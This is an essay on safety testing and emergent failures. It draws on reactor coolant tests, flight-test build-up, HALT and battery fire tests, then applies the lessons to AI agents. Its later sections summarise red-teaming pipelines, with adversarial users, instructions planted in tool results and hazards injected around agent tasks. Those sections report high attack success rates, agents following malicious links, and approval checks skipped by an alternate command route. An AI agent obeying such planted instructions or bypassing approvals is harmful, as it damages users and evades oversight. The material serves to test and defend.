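Some behaviour, such as a language model's next action or the path of boiling water through a ruptured reactor, can't be predicted from the design alone. Engineers can instead run the system, or a smaller version of it, and see what happens. Nuclear engineers in Idaho did this in 1970 and 1971 and found that a safety system that commercial reactors relied on might not work.

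### The Semiscale tests

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push hot water at high pressure through the core, which contains the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and much of the water turns to steam and leaves through the break. The fuel still gives off heat, so an emergency core cooling system uses gas pressure to force cold water from tanks into the reactor vessel. The safety analysis for commercial plants assumed that enough of this water would reach the core.

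Engineers built the Semiscale rig to check the computer models that predicted how coolant would behave after a pipe break, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*. The rig had a vessel, one loop with a pump and a steam generator, and 120 electric heaters in place of fuel. The heated part of its core was only 23 centimetres long. The engineers brought the water to more than 150 times atmospheric pressure, then burst a disc to imitate the break. About ten seconds later, the falling pressure allowed a valve to open, and emergency water flowed in from a tank. The tank held enough water to cover the core, so a calculation based only on volume would have predicted that the core would be covered.

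Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, *Proving the Principle*, reports that in a series of tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure in the coolant pipes unexpectedly kept all of the emergency water out of the core after certain kinds of break. Olson's (1972) *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* describes how the engineers looked for the reason.

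| Test | What the engineers changed | What happened to the emergency water |
|---|---|---|
| 845 | First run with emergency water, injected into the gap beside the core | Steam swept it straight out through the break |
| 846 | Injection into the space at the bottom of the vessel, a smaller break and a slower flow | Some collected, then left soon after injection ended |
| 847 | Different resistance to flow in the loop | As in 846 |
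| 848 | A valve to hold back the gas that drives the water out of the tank | As in 846 |
| 849 | Earlier closure of that valve, and a bypass round a low point in the loop | As in 846 |
| 850 | No emergency water, for comparison | None to observe |

In Tests 846 and 847, gas from the tank had followed the water into the vessel, so the engineers suspected that the gas was blowing the water out. In Test 848 they let only a little gas through and lost the water anyway. In Test 849 they let none through and also added the bypass, in case water trapped at the low point was acting as a plug and letting pressure build up behind it. The emergency water still left the vessel. Expelling it took two to three pounds per square inch (psi), but the pressure difference across the low point varied by only half a psi either way, so a plug there could not have been the cause.

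Olson developed a general explanation by comparing the runs with and without emergency water. For the first eight to ten seconds of injection, steam rushing backwards through the core towards the break carried most of the emergency water with it. About 25 kilograms flowed into the vessel in that time, yet the amount of water inside hardly changed. As the steam slowed, up to about 34 kilograms of water collected at the bottom, which was still too little to reach the core.

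The rising water then blocked the steam's way out. Pressure built up and pushed the water down, the steam escaped, and the water rose and blocked the path again. This cycle repeated about twice a second. Olson calls it "chugging" and thinks the same process eventually expelled nearly all the water. Overall, the temperatures of the heaters' metal casing did not differ significantly between the runs with emergency water and the run without it.

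Apart from the deliberate break, nothing in the rig had failed. The valve opened and the tank delivered its water at roughly the intended rate. The cooling failed because of how the steam and water interacted, which makes this an emergent failure.

### What a small rig could show about a full reactor

Olson warns that the differences between the rig and a large reactor "make invalid any direct extrapolation of the results". Aerojet Nuclear Company's *Semiscale blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) project test report*, on Test 845, gives the same warning. The rig's "core" and "steam generator" were called that out of habit and were not scale models of the real parts.

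There are physical reasons for the caution. Water boiling on hot metal was one suspected source of the steam behind the chugging, and a small vessel has more metal surface for each litre of water. Doubling every dimension of a vessel increases its surface fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each litre touches half as much metal. A full-sized reactor should therefore do better than the rig in this respect. But fuel keeps producing heat after a break, whereas the engineers switched off the rig's heaters within about eight seconds, so a reactor could also do worse.

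The tests refuted the general assumption that water will reach the core if a working system supplies enough of it, since one counterexample is enough to do so. They did not prove that a commercial plant would lose its emergency water, but anyone who still relied on the assumption for a large plant then needed a reason to think that the large plant was different.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, seems to have reasoned in a similar way. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Idaho scientists had to explain their findings in Washington to people who were reluctant to believe that the results could apply to large reactors. The Commission still adopted stricter requirements for licensing a plant, the Interim Acceptance Criteria, and put them into effect without the usual time for comment. It published them on 29 June 1971, about three months after the test series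 ended, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972). Two years later, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) set out the staff's position on permanent criteria and the changes from the interim policy.

*Light Water Reactor Safety Research in the United States*, by Bennett, Tong and Murley, also describes two versions of the computer codes that regulators came to use. The licensing version incorporates the acceptance criteria and so makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The "best estimate" version is meant to describe the plant realistically. Researchers check the codes against "integral" tests, in which all the main components of a system interact, and then use them to calculate what a full-sized reactor would do. The Commission also assigned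 the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), an experimental reactor in Idaho, to checking codes.

This is a sensible way to handle the problem of scale, because engineers don't have to assume that the reactor will behave like the rig. They correct a model using results from the rig, then use it to predict the reactor's behavior. The remaining danger is an effect that appears only at full size, which would be missing from both the rig and the corrected model.

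### The argument for testing first

The argument for testing first is that an analysis can list only the hazards its model can represent, and emergent failures come from interactions the model omits. When the system runs, its real parts can interact in ways nobody modeled, so running it should expose hazards that analysis would miss.

The claim about models is true almost by definition. A model of emergency cooling that includes the volume of water but not steam can't be used to predict that steam will block the water.

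The claim about emergent failures is too strong. A simple model can represent some of them, including the jam at the fire door. The claim is more plausible for emergent failures that remain after a competent analysis, since an analyst would probably have found most of the others. But this supports testing as well as analysing, because engineers who did a careful analysis in January and ran open-ended tests in March would see the same failures.

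Perhaps the one reason to test before analysing is that testers who have read a list of forty hazards tend to design tests for those forty and to interpret odd behaviour as an instance of one of them. This is plausible, but a team that analyses first can get much of the benefit by giving the list to only some of its testers.

The claim that running the system does not depend on the model is the least secure, as Semiscale shows. The engineers simulated a pipe break because earlier analysis had identified it as a severe accident. They knew that success would mean water in the core, and they chose where to put the instruments. The density gauge at the bottom of the vessel was level with the inlet pipe. Olson points out that about 28 litres of water could have lain below the gauge undetected, so he had to work out the amount from the flows in and out.

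The steam's behavior didn't depend on anyone's theory, but people's theories did affect which accident they chose to test and whether they could notice the result. Likewise, in the hospital, if nobody thought of closing a lift, testing would never show what the robots do when one is closed.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is harder to write in a test-first programme because the tester doesn't know what might go wrong. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding a reliable oracle the *oracle problem*.

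Test first does require a prior idea of harm, because a hazard can appear during a test without causing a loss. If three robots block the fire door during a test, nobody is harmed, because there is no fire. A tester who has never thought about exits will record only that a few deliveries were late. To recognize the hazard, the tester needs to know beforehand that people may have to get out through that door.

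Testing doesn't require a prior idea of the mechanism, though. Suppose the hospital's testers set an alarm for any robot that stands on an exit route for more than ten seconds. The alarm will catch robots that wait for one another, a robot with a flat battery, and a robot stopped by a cause nobody imagined. To write it, the testers need a list of losses and a rough idea of the states that lead to them, but not the unsafe control actions or causal scenarios of an STPA. They still rely on some theory, but they don't have to foresee the mechanism, which is usually the hard part of predicting an emergent failure.

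Testers can also use a comparison as an oracle, either between two runs, as the Idaho engineers did with Test 850, or between new software and the previous version. A comparison needs no rule about harm, but it shows only that something has changed, so someone still has to decide whether the change is dangerous. A human observer is another kind of oracle and can spot things that no rule covers, such as the queue across the lift. But observers are expensive, get bored, and may disagree with each other.

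Errors by automated oracles matter more when hazards are rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are hazardous, and an oracle correctly judges 95 per cent of the hazardous runs and 95 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag nine or ten of the hazardous runs and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Roughly five out of six flags will be false alarms, and someone has to review every flag.

### From a test run to the hazard log

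The exploratory procedure has seven steps, shown here for the hospital robots.

1. **Fix the losses.** Before the first run, the team lists the outcomes that must not happen and turns them into a few broad alarms, such as the one for robots on exit routes.
2. **Explore.** The testers vary the conditions without predicting a result for each run. They also log the runs in which nothing happened, because otherwise nobody can later distinguish a condition that was harmless from one that nobody tried.
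3. **Record anomalies.** An anomaly is anything the team did not expect, whether or not an alarm went off. The record should contain positions, commands and message times. "Robots stuck again" is not enough to work from.
4. **Reproduce them.** The testers repeat the run under the same conditions and count how often the anomaly returns.
5. **Group them.** The team sorts the anomalies by likely cause, so that twenty recordings of the same jam don't become twenty hazards.
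6. **Infer a cause.** The team proposes an explanation, works out what should happen if it is right, and changes one condition to check.
7. **Enter the hazard.** The log entry names the hazardous state, the triggering condition, the runs that support it and how sure the team is of the cause.

Reproducing an anomaly often takes more runs than people expect. If an anomaly appears in 5 per cent of runs under the same conditions, the chance of missing it in 20 repeats is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The team would need 59 repeats for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. An anomaly that doesn't come back should therefore stay on the record as unexplained rather than be deleted as a glitch.

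Anomalies are hard to group by cause because the robots' behavior doesn't reliably reveal the cause. Robots that stand still at the fire door may be waiting for one another or may have lost their radio link. Robots that wait for one another at a laundry hatch look like a minor nuisance, but they have the same problem as robots that wait for one another at the door. A practical criterion for grouping two anomalies is whether one fix would remove both.

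A test-first team also builds a model, once it starts looking for the cause of a failure. The Idaho engineers had two reasonable explanations, gas from the tank and a plug of water in the loop, and both were wrong. If they had stopped after Test 847 and fitted a gas valve, they would have fixed the wrong thing. The hospital team could check its explanation by simulating robots that ignore one another. If the explanation is right, the jam should disappear.

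The wording of the log entry also affects what gets fixed. "Three robots stuck at Door 4 on Tuesday" records one event, and someone may respond by widening Door 4. If the entry instead says "Robots block an exit route" and gives the simultaneous arrival of several robots as the triggering condition, it also covers the doors that the testers did not test.

### Automated tests of AI agents: VERA

Agents built on language models are well suited to the test-first approach. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a pipeline that automates much of the testing, from choosing the harms to judging the results.

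A language model processed about 800 research papers and sorted their contents into 124 kinds of harm, 77 methods of attack and 30 environments, such as email or payment services. There are 286,440 ways to combine one of each. The pipeline tried ten environments for each pair of harm and attack, then removed duplicates and combinations that made no sense, which left 39,078 goals. After further filtering, Feng and colleagues kept 1,600 test cases.

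Each case has a goal, a starting state and a *verifier*, which is a short program that checks whether the harm occurred. If the goal is to make the agent reveal a password stored with some code, for example, the starting state would include both. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated set of programs with its own email, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search. A second AI agent plays the user for up to ten turns and changes its approach when the first agent refuses.

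The verifier is the test oracle. It first checks the state of the sandbox after the run, for example whether money has moved. If that is inconclusive, it checks the agent's commands. It considers what the agent said only when the words themselves are the harm. This order makes sense because an agent may claim to have refused after carrying out the harmful command, or claim to have obeyed when it has done nothing.

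Feng and colleagues ran each case in three settings. The benign setting had no attack. In the second, the simulated user was hostile. In the third, the user was hostile and the pipeline also planted instructions in the results that the agent's tools returned.

| Agent framework | Attack succeeded: hostile user | Attack succeeded: hostile user and altered tool results | Benign setting: agent completed the task |
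|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.2% | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Codex | 91.1% | 95.8% | 69.1% |
| OpenClaw | 82.8% | 89.1% | 58.0% |
| Hermes | 93.4% | 97.8% | 74.8% |
| Average | 90.6% | 93.9% | 70.5% |

The very high attack rates are good evidence that these agents did not withstand persistent attacks. They apply to the models behind the agents at the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, and to an attacker who can try again after a refusal. They are much weaker evidence about undiscovered hazards, because the pipeline selected every harm before the run. It added a new harm to its list only if at least five papers or attack scenarios supported it, so it could not include a hazard that nobody had written about.

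The verifiers are narrow in the same way, because each one checks only for the harm named in its own case. If an agent kept the password secret but deleted a colleague's calendar, the verifier would normally record no violation. When the attacking agent reports that it has failed, the pipeline records a failure without running the verifier. Feng and colleagues designed this to avoid false alarms, but it means the pipeline will miss any harm the attacker did not notice.

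The benign runs are the most relevant to emergent failures, since nobody in them is trying to cause harm. But the 70.5 per cent is the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed, and these runs have no score for harm. Feng and colleagues subtract this figure from the 90.6 per cent and treat the 20-point gap as the effect of the adaptive attacker, which is a mistake because the 90.6 per cent measures violations. The logs of the benign runs exist, so someone could still search them for harm with broader oracles.

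### What existing test suites miss: SafeAudit

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, come closer to emergent failures. Their method, SafeAudit, assumes a user who is honest but perhaps hurried or vague, and it looks for harm in the sequence of an agent's actions. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, possibly malicious one. Each command is ordinary on its own, and the harm comes from how they fit together. (One could also call it a component failure, since the agent disregarded an instruction.)

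SafeAudit generates tests in two phases. A language model first lists realistic sequences of commands for a given set of tools and identifies where each could go wrong. For example, the agent might pick one of several matching contacts without asking, use an outdated figure, or fail to confirm that an action took effect. The model then turns each pattern into concrete cases with different users, such as a finance chief running a payroll or a charity treasurer paying out grants. In the main experiment, 25 patterns with 20 cases each gave 500 cases per environment.

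To find out whether an existing test suite already covers these cases, Chen and colleagues use a measure called *rule resistance*:

- A language model derives a safety rule from each case in the existing suite, in the form "must" or "must not".
- An algorithm and a human reviewer reduce the rules to a small set that still prevents the unsafe behaviour in the suite.
- The researchers add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and rerun the new cases. A case drops out as soon as the agent handles it safely.
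- The cases left at the end, divided by all the new cases, give the *uncovered rate*.

This is another form of the grouping criterion from the hospital. Two cases count as the same problem if the same rule prevents both, even if they look different.

Chen and colleagues report that existing suites leave more than 20 per cent of unsafe patterns uncovered, but their detailed results are more mixed. They applied SafeAudit to three suites, with four environments per suite and three models behind the agent, for a total of 36 combinations. The uncovered rate was above 20 per cent in 19 of them, and always below 20 per cent for the AgentHarm suite. SafeAudit found more unsafe patterns than either of the simpler generation methods in 31 of the 36 combinations.

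The measure also depends on the agent. On email tasks from the Agent-SafetyBench suite, the uncovered rate was 56.4 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8 per cent with the stronger GPT-5. The test suite was the same, so its gaps cannot explain the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to GPT-5's ability to apply a rule to situations the rule was not written for. A high uncovered rate can therefore mean the suite lacks a type of hazard, or the agent is bad at following rules.

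The oracle here is a language model that judges whether a run was unsafe, with a reported accuracy of 91.5 per cent. A case drops out the first time the judge passes it, so random errors tend to lower the uncovered rate. Consistent errors about one type of case would raise it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, SafeAudit's rate for email fell from 56.4 to 45.8 per cent, while a simpler method's rate rose from 31.8 to 33.6 per cent. SafeAudit still led, but by half as much. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

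### What developers of agents test

Most developers do nothing as elaborate as this. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026, each with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted the kinds of tests visible in the code:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
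|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with hostile instructions or other adversarial input | 8 | 5.1% |

In 45 of the projects, Dai and colleagues found a way for untrusted text, such as a web page, to influence a later command. Only one of those 45 had tests with hostile input. They also found that 152 of the 157 projects offered several routes to similar powers, so a check on one route might not cover another. For example, a program might ask for approval before an agent deletes a file directly, but not before the agent runs a command that deletes the same file, and both routes can still pass their own tests.

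These are counts of files in public repositories, so they do not measure how well the tests work and they exclude any that companies run in private. The researchers also developed their categories as they went along and did not measure how often two reviewers agreed. Still, misjudging a few projects would not produce a gap as wide as the one between 87 and 5 per cent.

Even the more advanced evaluations in these projects mostly check for expected behaviour, such as whether the agent selects the right tools in the right order. That is closer to theory-led validation than to exploration. Dai and colleagues recommend giving each powerful action a test that fails if someone removes the relevant approval, sandbox or other control. This would be a clear improvement, but it would only cover controls that somebody has already thought of.

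### Combining the two approaches

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, combines the two approaches in a loop. Engineers first use analysis to list hazards and the triggering conditions that could lead to them. They test these known scenarios to see whether the car behaves as predicted and whether the controls work. Then they explore unknown scenarios, for example by driving on public roads or simulating traffic with randomly varied conditions. They add any hazardous scenario they find to the known ones, look for its triggering condition, and change the car or its operating limits. They then return to the analysis, because the change may have created a new hazard.

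Suppose the hospital's engineers introduce the permission rule for fire doors, then find through exploration that waiting robots queue across the lift. Moving the queue would fix only that case. If the engineers follow the loop, they add waiting areas to the model and analyse where else a waiting robot could be dangerous. They may realise that robots also wait for chargers, which are next to a stairwell.

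The benefit depends on returning to the model. A team that only fixes each scenario as it appears will accumulate old tests but continue to miss the same kinds of hazards. The loop also has no clear stopping point, because a month of exploration that finds little may mean that few hazards remain or that the testers keep trying similar things.

Engineers can also use a hazard analysis to direct the exploration, an approach sometimes called hazard-based testing. The tester takes an unsafe control action from an STPA, or a deviation from a HAZOP study, and tries to make it happen by any available means, rather than checking that the system respects a constraint.

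For the fire door, one unsafe control action is the server granting entry to a second robot while the first is still inside. The HAZOP guideword "late" suggests causing this by delaying the robots' messages. Suppose the server withdraws a permission after eight seconds of silence, so that a robot with a dead radio cannot keep all the others out. The testers delay messages by zero to fifteen seconds, and when the delay exceeds eight seconds, the server gives the second robot permission to enter an occupied doorway. The analysis supplied the command and the guideword, and the test shows how long the delay has to be, how often the hospital's network produces one that long, and whether the two robots then get stuck.

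SafeAudit works in much the same way. Its first phase is a small hazard analysis that uses the language model to look for ways a sequence of commands could go wrong before any agent runs. When Chen and colleagues left out the analysis of sequences and prompted a model for unsafe cases directly, the uncovered rate was lower in all 36 combinations. This suggests that even a rough analysis can make exploration more productive. Nobody seems to have tried a full STPA on these suites for comparison.

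In all of these hybrids, analysis supplies the list of losses, most of the oracle and some idea of where to look. Running the system includes interactions that the analysts left out and shows how often something happens, which a control structure cannot show. It also exposes false assumptions, as Semiscale did. The engineers there had chosen the accident from an analysis and built the rig to check a computer model, but they still learned something the model had not predicted. They learned this because the rig contained real steam and because they kept investigating after the first explanation failed.

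## Raising the severity of tests in steps

Testers exploring a system must decide how hard to push it and in what order to run the tests. *Test severity* means how hard a test pushes the system, which is different from the severity of the harm it could cause. For example, running sixteen robots at high speed in an empty building is a severe test that can't hurt anyone, while running one robot on a busy ward is a mild test that could break a patient's hip.

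Testers can raise severity along several dimensions, shown here with invented settings for the hospital.

| Dimension | Mild setting | Severe setting |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 20 deliveries an hour | 60 deliveries an hour |
| Duration | One hour | Two weeks without a restart |
| Number of interacting agents | 4 robots | 16 robots |
| Injected faults | Everything works | One lift is out of service and radio messages arrive late |
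| Hostile inputs | Staff enter correct destinations | Someone enters false ones on purpose |
| Freedom of action | Robots follow fixed routes | Robots choose routes and call lifts themselves |
| Realism | Simulation | A ward with patients |

Long tests find problems that build up slowly, such as a log file that fills a robot's memory after nine days. Freedom of action matters most for AI agents, because an agent that can only read email can do far less damage than one that can also send it and pay bills.

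More realistic tests include things that a simulation leaves out, but their conditions aren't necessarily harsher. Teams often run harsh conditions in simulation and mild ones live, because a simulated hospital can have sixty robots and four fires, which would be too dangerous to try on a real ward. In *Testing for emergent behaviours in complex systems*, Moylan describes an intermediate step for automated cars. Engineers run as much of a car's real software and hardware as they can on a digital copy of a 32-kilometre loop of Oxfordshire roads, with simulated traffic and weather. Moylan, who works for a maker of driving simulators, argues that engineers must test beyond the design specifications to find emergent behaviour.

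### One change at a time, then several

Testers can find causes faster by changing one thing at a time. If they add robots, close a lift and delay the radio messages all at once, and an exit jams, any of the three changes could be the cause, whereas if they only add robots, they have one change to investigate.

Raising one condition at a time cannot find a failure that needs two changes together. When the hospital's testers delayed the robots' messages, the server let a second robot into an occupied fire doorway. Late messages would have done no harm with only one robot, and several robots would have taken turns if their messages had arrived promptly.

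Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical, but testing every pair of changes often is. With seven dimensions at three settings each, changing one dimension at a time from the mildest settings takes 15 tests, and adding every combination of two changes takes another 84. Beyond pairs, most teams have to choose combinations by judgement or use an algorithm to search for them.

Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, cites Mike Silverman's summary of results from electronics tests at one centre, where about 20 per cent of unique failures occurred only under combined stresses. On that figure, tests with single stresses, which are cheaper to run and easier to explain, would have found the other 80 per cent. The share of failures that occur only under combined stresses may well be higher in fleets of robots or agents, which interact more than the parts of a circuit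 board do.

### Build-up in flight testing

A multi-engine aeroplane has a minimum speed at which the pilot can still control it after an engine stops. Flight testers find that speed through a method called *build-up*. The crew starts at a higher speed, where they expect plenty of control, and slows down in steps.

*Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers the whole process. For the minimum-speed test, it runs roughly like this:

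1. The team lists the hazards of the manoeuvre with their causes and effects. In the FAA's example, the crew could lose control after slowing below the stall, the point at which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and hit the ground.
2. The team rates the risk. A project pilot or engineer can approve a low-risk plan, but a high-risk plan needs a section manager.
3. The team predicts what the aircraft will do and sets limits on the test. It also agrees on "knock-it-off" criteria, which are conditions for abandoning the test, and on who makes the call.
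4. The crew practises in a simulator or another aircraft where that is practical.
5. The crew flies the first, conservative test point.
6. Technically qualified people evaluate the data before the next point, and the team updates its predictions where it can.

Moving to the next step depends on people judging that they understand the last one. A flight that ends safely but contradicts the prediction is a reason to wait. The FAA's debriefing guide covers whether the build-up was adequate, whether the crew approached any limit, and which events left questions without adequate answers. Crews must also report an unexpected event that could have developed into an unsafe condition, even if it didn't.

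Build-up works best when behaviour changes smoothly, because testers can see warning signs in the trend. An aircraft that needs more and more rudder at each step, for example, is probably close to its limit. Build-up gives much less protection against a failure that appears suddenly. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) seems to reflect this, since it asks testers to take pride in identifying hazards over and above putting test events in a logical, incremental order.

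### Step-stress testing and HALT

Unlike flight testers, who try to stop before anything breaks, makers of circuit boards can afford to lose a few, and they break them on purpose in *highly accelerated life testing* (HALT). Electronic Design's *Let HALT Improve Your Product* (1999) describes how engineers increase stresses such as vibration, temperature cycling and power cycling in steps, well beyond anything expected in use, until the product fails.

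Suppose the robots' manufacturer tests the on-board controller this way. The engineers heat it by ten degrees, wait, check that it still works, and heat it again. At some temperature it stops. They then bring it back to room temperature. If it recovers, they have found what Accendo Reliability calls an operating limit, and if it stays dead, a destruct limit. (An operating limit in this sense is the point where the product stops working, usually well beyond the conditions in which its owner may use it.)

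The engineers then repair, replace or isolate whatever failed before raising the stress further, because the first failure hides the later ones. If a loose connector stops the controller at 70 degrees, nobody will learn that a chip fails at 80 until someone fixes the connector. After testing each stress alone, the engineers apply stresses in combination, such as heat with vibration. Finally, they find the root cause of each failure, improve the design and check the improvement.

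The target stress level depends on the test's purpose. CALCE's *Stress Test Background* recommends high stress for improving a design, but lower stress for screening products that customers will receive, so that those products have enough life left.

According to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), HALT engineers typically use only temperature and vibration as stresses, because humidity takes a long time to affect reliability. A controller could therefore survive HALT and still corrode in a damp hospital laundry.

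### Cells, modules, units and installations

Large batteries for the electricity grid can fail by *thermal runaway*, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can lose the heat and gives off flammable gas. The heat can set off the next cell. The North American fire test for these systems, UL 9540A, raises severity by testing larger and larger assemblies, which UL Solutions' *UL 9540A Test Method for Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS)* describes:

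- **Cell:** testers force one cell into runaway and measure how it behaves and how flammable its gas is.
- **Module:** they see whether runaway spreads from cell to cell, and how much heat and gas the module releases.
- **Unit:** they see whether fire spreads between the modules of a complete cabinet.
- **Installation:** they mainly test how well the fire protection system works.

Under the fourth edition, each level of the test had performance criteria, and testing stopped once a product met them, according to DNV (2023), an engineering and certification company. A product that didn't meet them moved up a level rather than failing, whereas in flight testing and HALT a good result leads to the next level. The reasoning is that if runaway in one cell never spreads to its neighbours, a bigger fire test would reveal little more.

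This is only safe if the larger assembly doesn't introduce a new problem. The Fire Safety Research Institute's *UL 9540A Installation Level Tests with Outdoor Lithium-Ion Energy Storage System Mockups* (2021) describes such a problem. In one test, runaway spread through the first unit both while water was flowing and after it stopped. Gas collected in the container until its concentration passed the upper flammability limit, above which there is too little air for the gas to burn. Opening the door lets in air and can make the mixture explosive. Testers could measure the gas from a single cell, but they needed a container to see it build up this way.

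Under the sixth edition, the result of a milder test no longer decides whether the severe one takes place. The American Clean Power Association (ACP, 2026) reports in a fact sheet that a large-scale fire test is now mandatory at the installation level, and that most lithium-ion batteries no longer need the unit-level test. UL Solutions still requires the unit-level test for home batteries and for systems with active equipment to stop runaway from spreading. Energy-Storage.news reports that in the new fire test, testers set a complete unit on fire with all detection and suppression disabled.

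The milder tests are still needed alongside the severe one. According to UL Solutions, the severe test assumes that an explosion has already happened, and testers deliberately ignite the escaping gas. Gas that burns as it escapes can't collect in the container, so the most severe fire test is a poor way to find out whether gas would build up and explode. That is a good reason to keep measuring gas at the cell and module levels.

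### Chaos engineering

Companies that run large websites inject faults into the live service, a practice called *chaos engineering*. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random while customers are using the service.

The engineers first choose a measurement that shows whether the service is healthy, such as the number of films that start each second. They predict that this measurement will stay the same when a particular server stops. They inject the fault for a small share of customers, perhaps 1 per cent, and compare them with a similar group that doesn't get the fault. If the gap between the groups exceeds a limit set in advance, software ends the experiment. If the groups stay similar, the engineers include more customers or choose a worse fault.

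Exposing only a small share of customers to a fault makes the test very realistic and limits the harm, because most customers never meet the fault. But the small share can hide an emergent failure. Suppose each customer's app repeats a failed request up to three times. If 1 per cent of requests fail, the repeats add at most 3 per cent to the traffic, which nobody will notice. If all requests fail for a minute, traffic can rise to four times its normal level and keep the service down after the original fault has gone, even though every app is following its specification. Engineers could repeat the small experiment many times without seeing this problem, because it depends on how many customers the fault affects at once.

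### Four, eight, twelve and sixteen robots

The same difficulty arises with the hospital's robots. Suppose the engineers simulate 200 eight-hour shifts for each fleet size and count the shifts in which robots block an exit.

| Robots | Shifts with a blocked exit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| 8 | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| 12 | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| 16 | 58 of 200 | 29% |

Suppose the manufacturer has delivered only eight of the twelve robots, so the team tests with four and eight and then stops. The team would correctly report that no exit was blocked in 400 simulated shifts and that doubling the fleet made no difference. A manager would naturally conclude that the stop rule is safe and approve the other four robots. With twelve robots and three shifts a day, the hospital would then have a blocked exit about every 11 days.

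The clean result at eight robots also doesn't prove that eight never jam. If a jam needs three robots at one door, then as a rough guess the risk grows with the number of possible trios, which is 56 for eight robots and 220 for twelve. Scaling the 3 per cent down by 56/220 gives about 0.8 per cent per shift, or one or two jams in 200 shifts. The chance of seeing none would still be about 22 per cent, so a fleet that jams every few weeks or months could produce the same clean result.

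The result with sixteen robots shows that the guess is incomplete. They make 560 trios, so the guess predicts about 8 per cent, but the simulation gave 29 per cent. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Perhaps a robot that waits at a door is still there when the next one arrives, so delays cause more delays. The engineers could test this by removing delayed robots from the simulation and seeing whether the rate falls.

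They should also check what else changed with the number of robots. If each robot brought its own list of deliveries, the delivery load rose with fleet size. Running sixteen robots with the deliveries of twelve would separate the two effects.

### When a severe test is not the hardest one

Engineers often save time by testing only the worst case, assuming that a system that passes a severe test will also pass a milder one. This assumption is fine for a shelf that holds 200 kilograms. It is less safe for a system that responds to stress, because the system may pass the severe test only because of that response, which a milder test may not trigger.

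A commissioning test at Wolsong 2, a nuclear reactor in South Korea, shows how this can happen. Reactors of its type, the CANDU 6, have 14 compartments of water, which absorbs neutrons and so lowers the reactor's power. Pumps send water into the compartments while it steadily drains out. If the pumps lose electricity, valves have to close the drain quickly, or the water level falls and the power rises.

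Chow, Delorme and colleagues report in *Simulations of Power Transients in a Loss of the Liquid-Zone-Control-System Pumps* that engineers cut the electricity to the pumps in March 1997 with the reactor at 0.1 per cent of full power. The power rose by about 25 per cent, to 0.125 per cent of full power. That is very little heat, but the percentage increase caused concern. The valves had taken an estimated two to four seconds to close.

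Chow and colleagues then simulated the same event at full and half power, with different delays in closing the valves.

| Delay before the valves close | Highest power, starting at full power | Highest power, starting at half power |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | 3–4% above the start | 3–4% above the start |
| About 2 seconds | 8% above, then an automatic cut | About 25% above the start |
| About 4 seconds | 8% above, then an automatic cut | About 60% above the start |

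With slow valves, the rise is much smaller from full power than from half power, because the control system drops absorber rods into the core when power in four or more zones exceeds 108 per cent of its normal value. Starting from half power, the reactor never gets near that threshold, so only the slower driven movement of the rods limits the rise. With fast valves, the starting power has little effect on the rise.

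If an engineer had tested the reactor only at full power, with a pass mark of 110 per cent, it would have passed with slow valves or even slower ones, because the automatic cut would have hidden the difference. The low-power test exposed the slow valves because it was too mild to trigger the cut.

A larger percentage rise isn't necessarily more dangerous. A rise of 60 per cent from half power reaches 80 per cent of full power, which is less than the reactor normally produces. The full-power figures are also predictions. Two computer codes agreed on them, but the control logic in both came from the same earlier program, and nobody had yet validated one of the codes in detail against events at a real plant. The explanation itself has better support, because when engineers fitted fast valves at Wolsong 3 and repeated the test in March 1998, the power rose by only an estimated 2 to 5 per cent.

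The hospital's robots could have a similar weakness. If they slow sharply in crowds, they may pass every test in a packed corridor but still be moving at full speed when they meet one running child in an empty corridor. After a system passes a severe test, the testers should find out which safeguards activated and repeat the test just below the point where each one activates.

### Four hazards in an AI agent's environment

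If stresses can hide one another, a test that combines them may be milder than it looks. Lia and Dipta (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* using BACKDROP, a method that plants hazards around tasks an agent could otherwise do.

The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps for things like email, shopping and payments. In one task, a user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has chosen. Lia and Dipta planted up to four hazards around each task:

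- **Authority:** someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. For example, a friend emails to suggest a different password.
- **Injection:** text in a record asks for an unrelated action, such as a small payment to a stranger.
- **Boundary:** someone asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- **Fault:** a command returns an error that doesn't reveal whether the command worked. Repeating it without checking could pay a bill twice.

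Each task ran in a clean version, in versions with one hazard each, and in a version with all the hazards that applied to it. The instruction and the correct result stayed the same across a task's versions, so any extra failures came from the surroundings or from chance. There were 618 tasks, 3,678 versions, 16 AI models and 202,290 runs.

| Hazards planted | Average share of tasks passed | Drop in percentage points |
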